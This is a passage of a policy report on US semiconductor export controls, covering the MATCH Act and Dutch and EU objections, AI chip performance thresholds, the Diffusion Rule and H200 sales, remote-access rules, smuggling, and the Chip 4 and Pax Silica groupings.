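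The White House reportedly asked congressional staff to limit the bill to equipment for advanced chips. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the lawmakers concerned to approve including it in the package, along with two bills on AI chips, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. Eastland's sources said the three bills had changed little. By 5 December congressional leaders had not released the package, so neither chamber had voted on the final text.

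The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, still hoped to change the outcome. In September he was confident of a compromise with Trump, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten* (2026). By late November he was preparing to raise the bill at the G20 summit in Miami while his government sought support from other European countries, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten to raise MATCH Act and US chip restrictions* (2026). The summit was due on 14 and 15 December, and Congress might already have voted by then.

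A companion measure, the STRIDE Act, is more cooperative. Just Security reports that the same House committee advanced it in April. It would require the State Department to agree shared objectives with allies and align controls across the whole chip supply chain, including design software, photoresists, speciality gases and skilled workers. Just Security calls it the carrot to MATCH's stick and suggests pairing it with trade benefits. The United States has already promised Taiwan better trading terms in an agreement that obliges Taiwan to build the foreign direct product rule into its own regulations.

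STRIDE is not among the three chip measures that Eastland lists in the defence package. The Senate version of MATCH calls "positive incentives" the best route to agreement, but it only provides for officials to assess them and offers allies nothing specific. If MATCH passes without STRIDE, the main thing American negotiators can offer under it is relief from the threatened controls.

### The sponsors' case

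The sponsors' most persuasive argument is about servicing the hundreds of immersion machines that China already owns, which a ban on new sales would leave in place. According to ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron keep engineers at their customers' factories to recalibrate tools and replace parts, and some experts expect the tools to fail within a year without this work. American toolmakers cannot legally do this work in advanced Chinese factories, but their Dutch and Japanese competitors largely still can.

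American companies also complain of unequal treatment because their sales to restricted Chinese firms fell while ASML's and Tokyo Electron's rose. The House text addresses this complaint with a clause under which nothing in the act directs officials to adopt American controls that allies do not match.

A statute would also last longer than a regulation. BIS can loosen its own rules at any time, but an administration that wanted to trade away statutory controls in a deal with Beijing would first have to persuade Congress to change the law. ChinaTalk notes that BIS has made no substantive update to its controls on chipmaking tools since December 2024.

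Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, overstates the bill's effect when he says of the tools it covers, "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips". ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly hire their service engineers in China, and ChinaTalk expects Chinese factories to recruit many of them if the companies withdraw. Spare parts would be harder to replace. The lasers in DUV machines wear out, and the usual suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan. But a Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might offer a substitute, and an unofficial trade in parts already exists.

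A servicing ban would therefore probably reduce the number of working chips and raise costs without stopping production. It might also backfire. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography specialist cited by Hindustan Times, expects that the machines would then pass to a Chinese company, Shanghai Aishengna, which could take them apart and study their data. Under the softer rule that Eastland describes, the effect would depend largely on how many servicing licences BIS grants.

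### Objections from the allies, industry and China

The Dutch government, which has restricted ASML's sales since 2019, objects to the bill mainly on the grounds that each country should set its own export rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the Dutch foreign ministry calls extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". European members of CoCom made the same complaint about American re-export rules. Just Security adds that the Netherlands fears Chinese retaliation, which an American law would not protect it from.

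Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, raised the bill with his American counterpart in November. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported him as saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that "there is no leakage" from Europe's system. He may be right if leakage means smuggling, since ASML sold its machines to China legally. But the bill's sponsors object to legal sales, and the figures for the NXT:1980i support their complaint.

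Europeans can also point to American inconsistency. The Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China case by case, and Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. An ally might reasonably ask why its toolmakers should give up Chinese customers to slow AI chip production while American firms sell AI chips to China. The two AI chip bills in the defence package would weaken this argument if they passed.

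ASML objects that the bill would help its future competitors. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the restrictions would accelerate China's development of rival technology. ASML has a large commercial interest in opposing them, because China provided 29.1% of its sales in 2025, about €9.5 billion, and ASML expects that share to be about 20% in 2026. But there is independent evidence that Chinese suppliers are gaining market share. The broker Bernstein estimates that they made over a quarter of tool sales in China in 2026, up from under a tenth in 2021.

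That growth happened under controls much weaker than MATCH and with heavy Chinese subsidies, so it does not show how much more growth a ban would add. The risk also differs by tool. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese etching and deposition machines are already at or near the level that advanced factories need, so Tokyo Electron and its American competitors could lose those customers for good. In lithography, China still has no proven domestic equivalent to ASML's immersion machines for mass production, so ASML's argument is weaker for its own products than for other companies'.

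The bill would also affect chips that have little to do with AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and it could not expand that production without new DUV machines. Hindustan Times warns that supplies of older memory chips would suffer too, while buyers are counting on Chinese output to bring down prices.

Japan has been much quieter than the Netherlands, though both governments declined to comment publicly on the bill in April, according to Tom's Hardware. Japan has at least as much reason to worry, because Tokyo Electron depends on China for a larger share of its revenue than ASML does and faces stronger Chinese competitors. China has also shown that it will use its own export controls to punish Japan. Silence may be safer for a government that wants to offend neither the United States nor China, but it leaves the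 Dutch to lead the opposition.

China's foreign ministry calls US restrictions "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and has promised countermeasures. Just Security explains that regulations introduced in April 2026 give the government a legal tool for this, letting it forbid foreign companies operating in China to comply with extraterritorial laws it considers unjustified. ASML could then be breaking Chinese law if it stopped servicing a Chinese factory because of an American rule, and American law if it continued. Just Security argues that this is a reason for allies to adopt the controls as their own, because China could then no longer treat them as a foreign government's orders.

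### Deadlines and presidential discretion

Some American critics accept the aim of tighter controls but want the president to decide when and how to press for them. The opinion newsletter amuse on X points out that existing law already directs the president to seek matching controls from allies "to the extent possible", and that he can tighten controls, deny licences and offer concessions to get them. In 2025 Trump suspended a rule on subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies for a year, and China suspended new controls on rare earths in return, an exchange that a mandatory rule would have prevented.

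The newsletter describes a similar hypothetical bargain with Jetten. The Netherlands offers to stop servicing the best machines at several advanced Chinese factories, share intelligence on buyers and let Americans verify compliance. In return, it can keep deciding case by case whether to allow sales to some older factories. A president might prefer this to broader controls that take longer to work, but under MATCH he could accept it only if it had the same practical effect as American controls.

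On 16 October the National Association of Manufacturers, the National Foreign Trade Council and SEMI, which represents toolmakers, warned senators that technical definitions written into law become outdated. CoCom's computer thresholds had this problem even though its members could revise them without legislation. The MATCH Act reduces the risk by requiring officials to review the list of tools every year, but it also sets a minimum list that they cannot freely shorten.

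Flexible diplomacy has had mixed results with the Dutch. Private pressure stopped the first EUV sale, but the Netherlands began to license two older ASML machines only after the United States had claimed jurisdiction over them. The newsletter treats that as a success for flexible diplomacy, but the sequence resembles what MATCH prescribes, in which the United States imposes a rule first and withdraws it when the ally acts. The Dutch rule that replaced the American one allowed most of the trade to continue, which is why the sponsors want to test what effect allied controls have as well as whether they exist.

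It is harder to judge whether a deadline would produce agreement. A deadline makes the American threat more believable, but the Dutch have so far responded by lobbying Congress and gathering European support. Their trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, has said he will ask the administration not to enforce the bill if it passes.

### The EU Blocking Statute

Sjoerdsma also wants a joint European response, and the French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, has said that "all European Union instruments remain available". One of them is the Blocking Statute, Regulation 2271/96, which the EU adopted in 1996 to counter American sanctions on foreign companies that did business with Cuba, Iran and Libya.

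The statute forbids EU companies to comply with foreign laws listed in its annex. European courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on those laws, and companies can sue in Europe to recover losses the laws cause them. A company that would suffer serious damage by disobeying the foreign law can ask the European Commission for permission to comply.

The annex was written for sanctions, mainly those on Cuba and Iran, and does not include US export controls on chipmaking tools. If the MATCH Act became law, the Commission could add it to the annex unless the European Parliament or the member states objected. The Commission used this procedure in 2018, when the United States restored sanctions on Iran. Many large European companies left Iran anyway, because access to American customers and banks was worth more to them than business in Iran.

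ASML would face a similar choice on a larger scale. It needs American components, including lasers from Cymer's plant in San Diego, and sells to American chipmakers. If the EU forbade it to obey the MATCH Act, Washington could cut off those supplies. ASML could ask for permission to comply, which would defeat the purpose of listing the act. It could also turn down Chinese orders and cite commercial reasons. In Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company may have to prove that such reasons are genuine. But it also said that judges must weigh the losses the company would suffer by defying American law.

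The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, fits the dispute better. It applies when another country uses trade measures, or the threat of them, to force a policy choice on the EU or a member state. The EU can then respond with tariffs or limits on access to public contracts, so the burden would fall on American exporters and ASML would not have to break US law. A qualified majority of member states must first agree that coercion has occurred, and they would risk a wider trade conflict with the United States over one Dutch company's sales to China. Threatening to use the instrument would be most useful during the negotiating period, while American officials could still accept a compromise on what counts as the same practical effect.

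## US rules on who may buy AI chips

The United States can mostly act alone in controlling sales of finished AI chips, because the foreign direct product rule gives it jurisdiction over them in every country. For chipmaking tools, it has to persuade or pressure the Netherlands and Japan, which license their own companies' exports. Since October 2022, Washington has changed its limits on chips several times, first to cover chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within them, and later to allow some powerful chips into China in return for a share of the revenue.

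### The performance threshold

The US rules sort chips by computing power. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which manufacturers count as two operations, hence the factor of 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied, and if a chip can work with several sizes, the highest TPP counts. In practice, an exporter can multiply the speed on the data sheet by the number of bits. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

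A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimetres. This makes it harder to avoid the controls by splitting one powerful processor into several small ones.

Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip falls under the controls if it meets any of these tests:

- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

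Applied to Nvidia's H100, its flagship of 2022, and to the H20, a version it made for China, the formula gives these results.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 trillion | 296 trillion |
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Processor area | 814 mm² | 814 mm² |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Result | Controlled | Not controlled |

The H20's TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 limit, so only the third test remains, and the processor's large area helps it pass. Nvidia made the H20 from the H100 by reducing the number of working cores, which lowers the TPP without shrinking the processor. With the same TPP and an area of 740 square millimetres or less, the H20 would have reached a density of 3.2 and failed the third test.

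The first US threshold, set in October 2022, was based on both a chip's computing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, whose links ran at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 for the A100 and H100. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its AI language model. The 2023 rule dropped the link-speed test, which brought both chips under the controls. The following month, Nvidia announced its second redesign, the H20 and two smaller models.

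The new formula also left out how fast a chip can fetch data from memory. It measures calculation speed, which matters most for training a model, but running a finished model, known as inference, usually depends more on memory speed. Tom's Hardware puts the H20 at 3.3 to 6.69 times slower than the H100 in AI work, but SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* found one of the new chips more than 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, adds that inference has become part of how developers train and improve models. CoCom's computer limits failed because ordinary machines caught up with them, whereas here the company subject to the limit could read the formula and design a chip just below it.

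### The AI Diffusion Framework

Despite controls on sales to China, Chinese companies could still obtain chips through third countries. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which set terms for exporting AI chips worldwide. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the rule's three tiers.

| Tier | States | Access to AI chips |
|---|---|---|
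| 1 | 18 allies, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | No cap for companies based in these states and building there |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Singapore, Poland and the Gulf states | A cap for each country, with more for approved companies |
| 3 | Arms-embargoed states such as China, Russia and Iran | Presumption of denial |

All the main producing states were therefore in the top tier. Each second-tier country could import the equivalent of 49,901 H100s through 2027, or about 790 million TPP. Orders of up to 1,699 H100 equivalents needed only a notification and did not count towards the cap. Because the cap was set in TPP, it allowed fewer chips as they became more powerful. CSIS calculated that 50,000 H100s were equivalent to about 13,200 of Nvidia's newer GB300s.

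Companies that wanted to build more in the second tier could apply for one of two authorisations. The universal authorisation was open to companies from first-tier countries. American holders had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and at least three quarters in the first tier, and could keep no more than 7% in any one second-tier country. The national authorisation let a company from a second-tier country reach about 320,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2027.

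Applicants for the universal authorisation had to meet 19 requirements. They had to report where they installed chips, protect them in transit, vet staff, keep records and dispose of old hardware securely. The strictest rules concerned model weights, the numbers that encode what an AI system has learned. Companies had to limit how fast anyone could copy data out of the system and notify the authorities when they trained an advanced model. Second-tier applicants also had to show that they were cutting supply-chain ties with China. The framework therefore made access conditional, on terms set by the US government alone.

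Many of the objections came from countries that had expected better treatment. Poland and the Baltic states had supported American security policy, but the rule put them in the same tier as Yemen. Malaysia had the most to lose commercially, because it was on course to have the third-largest data centre capacity in the world by 2026. Defenders of the rule replied that more than three quarters of AI data centre capacity was already in the first tier, so the caps would affect few countries. CSIS thought this argument overlooked the political damage of telling a country it may not try to compete. It expected some second-tier states to build their own technology or turn to openly published models, many of them Chinese, because the rule's controls on model weights did not cover them.

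*The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) defends the tiers but recommends changes. It suggests moving Israel, Switzerland and the whole EU, including Poland, into the top group and raising India's cap. It also recommends cutting the limit for small orders to about 300 H100 equivalents, because a buyer could set up many shell companies and order the maximum through each.

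The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, just before companies had to comply with it. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had warned that controls on a few suspect countries would push smuggling elsewhere, perhaps to other parts of Asia or to Latin America. When BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, it imposed new licence requirements on four South-East Asian countries and Brazil.

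### Selling the H20 and H200 to China

In spring 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, although the chip was below the published threshold. In August it approved sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip on condition that the US government received 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service pointed out two possible legal problems. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control statute bars BIS from charging fees for licences. Former officials objected that the United States had previously refused to bargain over security controls.

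China was less eager for the chips than Washington had assumed. Chinese regulators raised security concerns about the H20 and then banned its import, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025).

President Trump refused in November 2025 to let Nvidia sell China a version of its newer Blackwell chip, but on 8 December he agreed to sales of the H200. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so it has the same total processing performance (TPP), nearly seven times that of the H20. The US government's share of the sales revenue was now 25%, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

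BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. It opened case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The second limit covers the quality that made the H20 useful for inference. An applicant also had to certify that:

- shipments of the product to China would not exceed half of those to customers in the United States
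- the sale would not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from chips for American users
- the buyer would screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote use
- an independent American laboratory would test samples from each shipment in the United States

Only exports from the United States qualified. Shipments directly from Taiwan to China still faced a presumption of denial, so Taiwanese-made chips had to enter the United States first, which let the US government collect its share as an import tariff.

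CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, estimated that the 50% limit would let China buy about 850,000 H200s. That is half the number sold to American customers, assuming they bought 85% of the roughly two million H200s Nvidia had sold. IFP, which opposed the sales, calculated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips produced in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would reduce that lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and on how much American developers used a faster mode in newer chips.

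Actual sales fell far short of these figures. On 24 February 2026, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Eastland reports that by November, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s there and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China.

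### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot buy an AI chip may still be able to rent one in another country. The chip stays in a data centre there, and the company uses it over the internet. CSIS expected ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts of data centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027.

For years BIS held that a company selling computing power was not exporting anything, because it sent the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls BIS's November 2026 rule a major departure from that position. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent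 in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed state. BIS decides applications case by case.

The limit is 12 million TPP (total processing performance), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 758 H100s or, at CSIS's conversion rate, about 200 GB300s, fewer than three racks of 72. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work across them. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt, which matters to Chinese shopping and social media companies.

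The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre in Thailand begins renting to a Chinese company above the limit, its owner needs a US licence even if it bought the chips legally for someone else. Data centres that already had such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get one. Exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers and treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

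BIS says the new control extends an existing one, since its October 2023 rule already restricted exports "for an entity" based in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) objects that the older rule did not expressly mention rented computing, and that companies built data centres across South-East Asia believing such rentals were legal. BIS had supported a bill to regulate remote access, which suggests that it doubted its existing powers. A court could therefore find that the rule exceeds its authority. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the two AI chip bills in the pending defence package, has its own provisions on remote access and could settle the question.

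The withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule may have opened another gap. Quartz (2026) reports that after May 2025, Chinese companies may have used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Blackwell chips without the required licences. According to Holland & Knight (2026), when BIS restated the licence requirement a year later, it let "bona fide operators" keep using the chips they had but did not define the term.

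### Smuggled chips and location checks

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because smuggling leaves little public evidence. The median is about a sixth of the number of H200s that the January 2026 rule could have allowed China to buy legally. Licensing policy can therefore affect how much computing power China acquires more than customs enforcement does.

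The Chip Security Act, the other AI chip bill in the defence package, addresses smuggling directly. Eastland reports that it would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But on 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" customers outside the United States, whose main business is renting out AI chips, to use a monitoring program called Fleet Intelligence. The program can record where processors are, which gives US officials something to audit.

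One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A server at a known place sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending the question, the chip must be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. A server in Singapore could confirm that a chip was still in the region, but not which building it was in.

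Such checks would not solve the whole problem. A smuggler could disconnect a chip from the internet. The only sign that something was wrong would then be the owner's failure to respond, which somebody would have to investigate. Nvidia's requirement covers neoclouds but not every foreign buyer. A location check also does nothing about remote access, because a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia is still at its documented location.

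The AI Overwatch Act deals with legal sales and aims to stop companies from selling chips as advanced as Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Trump already opposes such sales, so the main effect would be to prevent a policy change like the one on the H200. Sales of the H200, which is one generation older, would still depend on licensing policy.

### What the other producing states decided

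The four other main producing states had little formal part in making these rules. BIS listed discussions with allies among its reasons for revising the controls in 2023, but it adopted the 2023 and November 2026 rules as interim final rules, which it can put into force before considering public comments. The January 2026 rule on the H200 had no prior comment period. Allied governments could lobby Washington, but unlike CoCom members, they could not veto a sale to China.

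The rules favour American companies over those from other producing states. The H200 policy protected American customers' share of foundry capacity, most of it in Taiwan, but not the share of buyers in Japan or the Netherlands. Under the November rule, a South Korean cloud company needs a licence to install Nvidia chips in Malaysia, while an American competitor is exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The Diffusion Framework would have let companies from any first-tier state apply for the universal authorisation, and they lost that chance when it was withdrawn.

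The November rule narrows the ways a foundry can show that an advanced processor is not a controlled data-centre chip. It treats Taiwan as an ally in one respect, because designers based there, like those in many allied countries, can still qualify as "authorized". Designers based in Israel cannot, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Taiwanese factories must therefore sort their customers into categories that BIS defines.

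Taiwan also requires permits to export certain strategic high-tech goods. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to the list of organisations that Taiwanese companies may supply with these goods only with government approval. This gives Taiwanese officials their own grounds to investigate cases like the discovery of TSMC components in a Huawei processor. American officials have jurisdiction over those components but cannot search premises in Taiwan. Taiwan's rules do not determine how many Nvidia chips China or Malaysia may buy.

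South Korea is the clearest example of how uneven the burden of US export controls can be. In August 2025 the United States allowed the American company Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China. The following month it withdrew Samsung and SK Hynix's standing permission to bring American tools into their Chinese factories without individual licences, effective at the end of the year. As memory makers, however, both South Korean companies stood to gain from any AI chips sold to China.

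The United States also used export controls to bargain with China. In 2025 it began requiring licences to export chip design software to China, then dropped the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American companies. Allies that give up sales to support a common policy have no assurance that the United States will not trade that policy away.

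It is harder to show that any of this made allies less cooperative. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned in 2025 that Japan and the Netherlands might refuse further restrictions on tools, or relax existing ones, if Washington denied chips to its allies. Their warning was not about selling chips to China. Neither country has repealed its main controls since the H20 and H200 decisions. The Dutch objection to the MATCH Act is mainly about who sets Dutch export rules, so it does not depend on the H200 sales. The sales do make further restrictions harder to justify to an ally. The AI Overwatch Act would only partly change that, because the president could still allow H200s into China.

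## Chip 4 and Pax Silica

The United States has written most of its AI chip rules by itself, but since 2022 it has also tried to bring other producing states into a standing group. Chip 4, a proposal to Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, produced little beyond talks. Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, has about 26 signatories, a planned fund and several projects. So far it has mainly promoted trade and investment in the AI supply chain, and its members have not agreed on common chip controls.

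### Chip 4 and the Semi7 proposal

In March 2022 the Biden administration invited Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to coordinate chip policy with the United States. The four dominated chip design, advanced fabrication, memory and materials. American officials presented the group as a way to secure supplies after the pandemic shortages, but many South Koreans expected it to become a means of restricting China.

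South Korea took months to decide whether to take part in Chip 4, because its chipmakers depended heavily on sales and factories in China. China had punished South Korean companies in 2017 after their government agreed to host an American missile-defence system, and joining a group that included Taiwan risked angering it again. South Korea was also in a dispute with Japan, which had required licences for exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea since 2019. South Korea eventually agreed to attend Chip 4 talks but insisted that the group was not aimed at any country.

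Officials held a preliminary online meeting in September 2022 and a more senior one in February 2023. Taiwan's foreign ministry said the February meeting dealt with supply-chain resilience and possible future cooperation. The four governments announced no joint controls, subsidies or stockpiles, and public attention to Chip 4 gradually faded.

Its membership was probably a major reason for this. The United States needed Dutch help with chipmaking tools to make its October 2022 controls effective, but the Netherlands was not in Chip 4. South Korea was a member but had strong reasons to avoid any commitment to restrict its memory sales.

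An article in The Diplomat, written after those controls, proposed a larger group called the Semi7, made up of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain, with the EU as an observer. The article argued that existing small groups had too few members to see the whole supply chain, while bodies such as the WTO had too many to reach agreement.

The seven would begin by jointly mapping their supply chains to find the steps most exposed to a crisis over Taiwan. They would then coordinate export controls and investment restrictions, and help pay for new plants in cheaper countries such as Vietnam and Malaysia. The article called joint defensive measures such as export controls by far the most complicated of these tasks. Critics doubt that the seven could agree, because they differ about how dangerous China's chip industry is. The article argued that a crisis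 over Taiwan is the greater concern, and that the other six all worry about how much chip production is concentrated there.

Taiwan has a different interest, as the article briefly acknowledges. Other countries' dependence on its factories gives them a reason to protect it, so helping them diversify could make Taiwan less safe. The Semi7 remains a proposal.

### Who joined Pax Silica

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, created Pax Silica, whose name is Latin for "silicon peace". The United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore, Israel and Britain signed its founding text in Washington on 12 December 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). Asia Times reports that the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates took part in the summit without signing,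 and that Taiwan attended as a special guest.

Qatar signed in January 2026 and the UAE soon afterwards. India followed in February, and in May Norway became the 15th signatory, according to dpa-AFX's *Norway Joins US-led Pax Silica Initiative* (2026). The largest group joined around a second summit in Washington in June. Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China* lists ten new members: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. Probably only nine were new, because InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ πιέζουν την ΕΕ για ένταξη στο Pax Silica* (2026) had already listed Greece as a signatory in March. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, a timeline by a Washington think tank, puts the total at 25 by August, and The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, puts it at 26 by November.

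The EU joined after some resistance. In March, according to InfoCom, member states rejected the European Commission's request to open talks while they were debating how far to depend on American technology. Helberg was then touring Europe and saying that EU laws such as the AI Act killed innovation. By late June the Commission had signed on behalf of the EU, and in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) it cited new opportunities for European business. The Dutch government signed the same week, despite its quarrel with Washington over the MATCH Act.

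Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors but has not signed the Pax Silica declaration. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) reports that Taiwan and the United States issued a joint statement on the declaration and on economic security in January 2026, and that American officials have hinted Taiwan might sign one day. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026) calls Taiwan a "non-signatory participant" and reports that its deputy minister of digital affairs, Isabel Hou, represented it at the June summit.

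The obstacle for Taiwan is probably diplomatic, since none of the founding signatories has formal relations with it. Taiwan's government seems keen to take part. James Huang, the head of Taiwan's trade promotion agency, called Pax Silica "a very, very important alliance" in *Pax Silica could boost Taiwan-Philippines tech ties, Taiwan trade chief says* (2026). Taiwan has also accepted firmer obligations in bilateral dealings with the United States, including a promise to incorporate the foreign direct product rule into its own regulations.

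The table shows where the five main producing states stand in each group.

| | Chip 4 | Semi7 (proposed) | Pax Silica Declaration | San Francisco Declaration, 15 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Signed December 2025 | Signed |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Signed December 2025 | Signed |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Signed December 2025 | Signed |
| Taiwan | Yes | Yes | Not signed; joint statement with the United States | Not signed |
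| Netherlands | No | Yes | Signed June 2026 | Not among the first ten signers |

### What the founding declaration commits members to

The founding declaration encourages partnerships in minerals, energy, transport, manufacturing, networks, software and AI models, as well as semiconductors. The signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and to protect private investment from dumping and overcapacity. They also say they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology.

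The passage closest to export control recognises the importance of "cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies" to protect sensitive technologies. The word "respective" means each government keeps its own rules. Signatories do not have to adopt controls, refuse licences or tell each other about sales.

NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* prints a harsher version of the text, which refers to "coercive dependencies" and to building only networks free from control by "countries or entities of concern". Neither phrase is in the Australian government's version. It is unclear whether the harsher text was an earlier draft, but it is closer to the way American officials talk about China.

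The Pax Silica Declaration is non-binding, as *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain* (Ng, 2025) and many later reports point out. That alone would not prevent Pax Silica from governing chip exports, since CoCom had no treaty either. But CoCom's members reviewed one another's most sensitive sales, and Pax Silica has no comparable procedure.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the initiative as a reversal of the AI Diffusion Rule, because it offers partners access to technology and had no licensing requirements as of March. That change matters most to India, Singapore and the UAE, which the rule had placed in its second tier. *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Coalition To Secure Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Ahmad, 2026) reports that S. Krishnan, the official who signed for India, said the country joined for access to technology and a place in the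 supply chain.

The practical benefits of membership are still modest. The Atlantic Council reports that signatories will get "concierge" help buying American AI products, but that foreign companies appear to be ineligible for the consortia that the US government is forming to export them. Membership also has not exempted foreign cloud companies from American licensing, even those from founding signatories such as South Korea.

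### The fund and the projects

In March 2026 Helberg announced an investment consortium for energy, critical minerals and semiconductor supply chains. Techstrong.it's *Trump Administration Eyes $4 Trillion Global Investment Fund to Shield Supply Chains* gives its size as $4 trillion. Participation is voluntary, so that figure does not measure money committed to projects. The United States planned to contribute $250 million, or about $1 in every $16,000.

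Even that sum was uncertain late in the year. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the State Department had said only that it intended to allocate the money. The article could not establish how much Congress had approved or the department had spent. A Senate committee has asked the department for a strategy that covers Pax Silica.

An official grant notice, *NOFO FY26 Pax Silica AI Assistance Project 2*, describes the fund as seed money for pilot projects. The purposes it lists include reducing dependencies, exploring joint investment and protecting sensitive technologies. It also promises multi-billion-dollar deals for American companies and thousands of American jobs.

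The project most directly relevant to chip controls is PaxPass, a cargo-verification system planned to start in Panama. The State Department's August call for bids appears to describe the same system under the name Silicon Highway. The system would compare cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, use cryptography to verify shipments, and use AI to assess each one's risk. Trusted shipments would clear customs faster, giving exporters a reason to supply accurate data, and inspectors would concentrate on the rest.

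A system like this could reveal when a crate of servers did not match its papers. But smugglers would be unlikely to volunteer for it, and American concern about the diversion of chips to China has centred on South-East Asia, far from Panama. The State Department proposed spending up to $50 million to run the pilot and extend it to other countries. Bureaucracy Times had found no confirmed recipient of the money by 17 November, three months after applications closed.

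The largest project is a planned 4,000-acre industrial zone in New Clark City, north of Manila. Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026) reports that companies there could pay no tax for up to seven years and reduced taxes for up to 20 more, and could lease land for 99 years. The Philippine science secretary, Renato Solidum, expects the zone to produce semiconductors for AI rather than host data centres. Huang thinks the Philippines could become a centre for chip packaging, which might eventually reduce dependence on Taiwan for that step.

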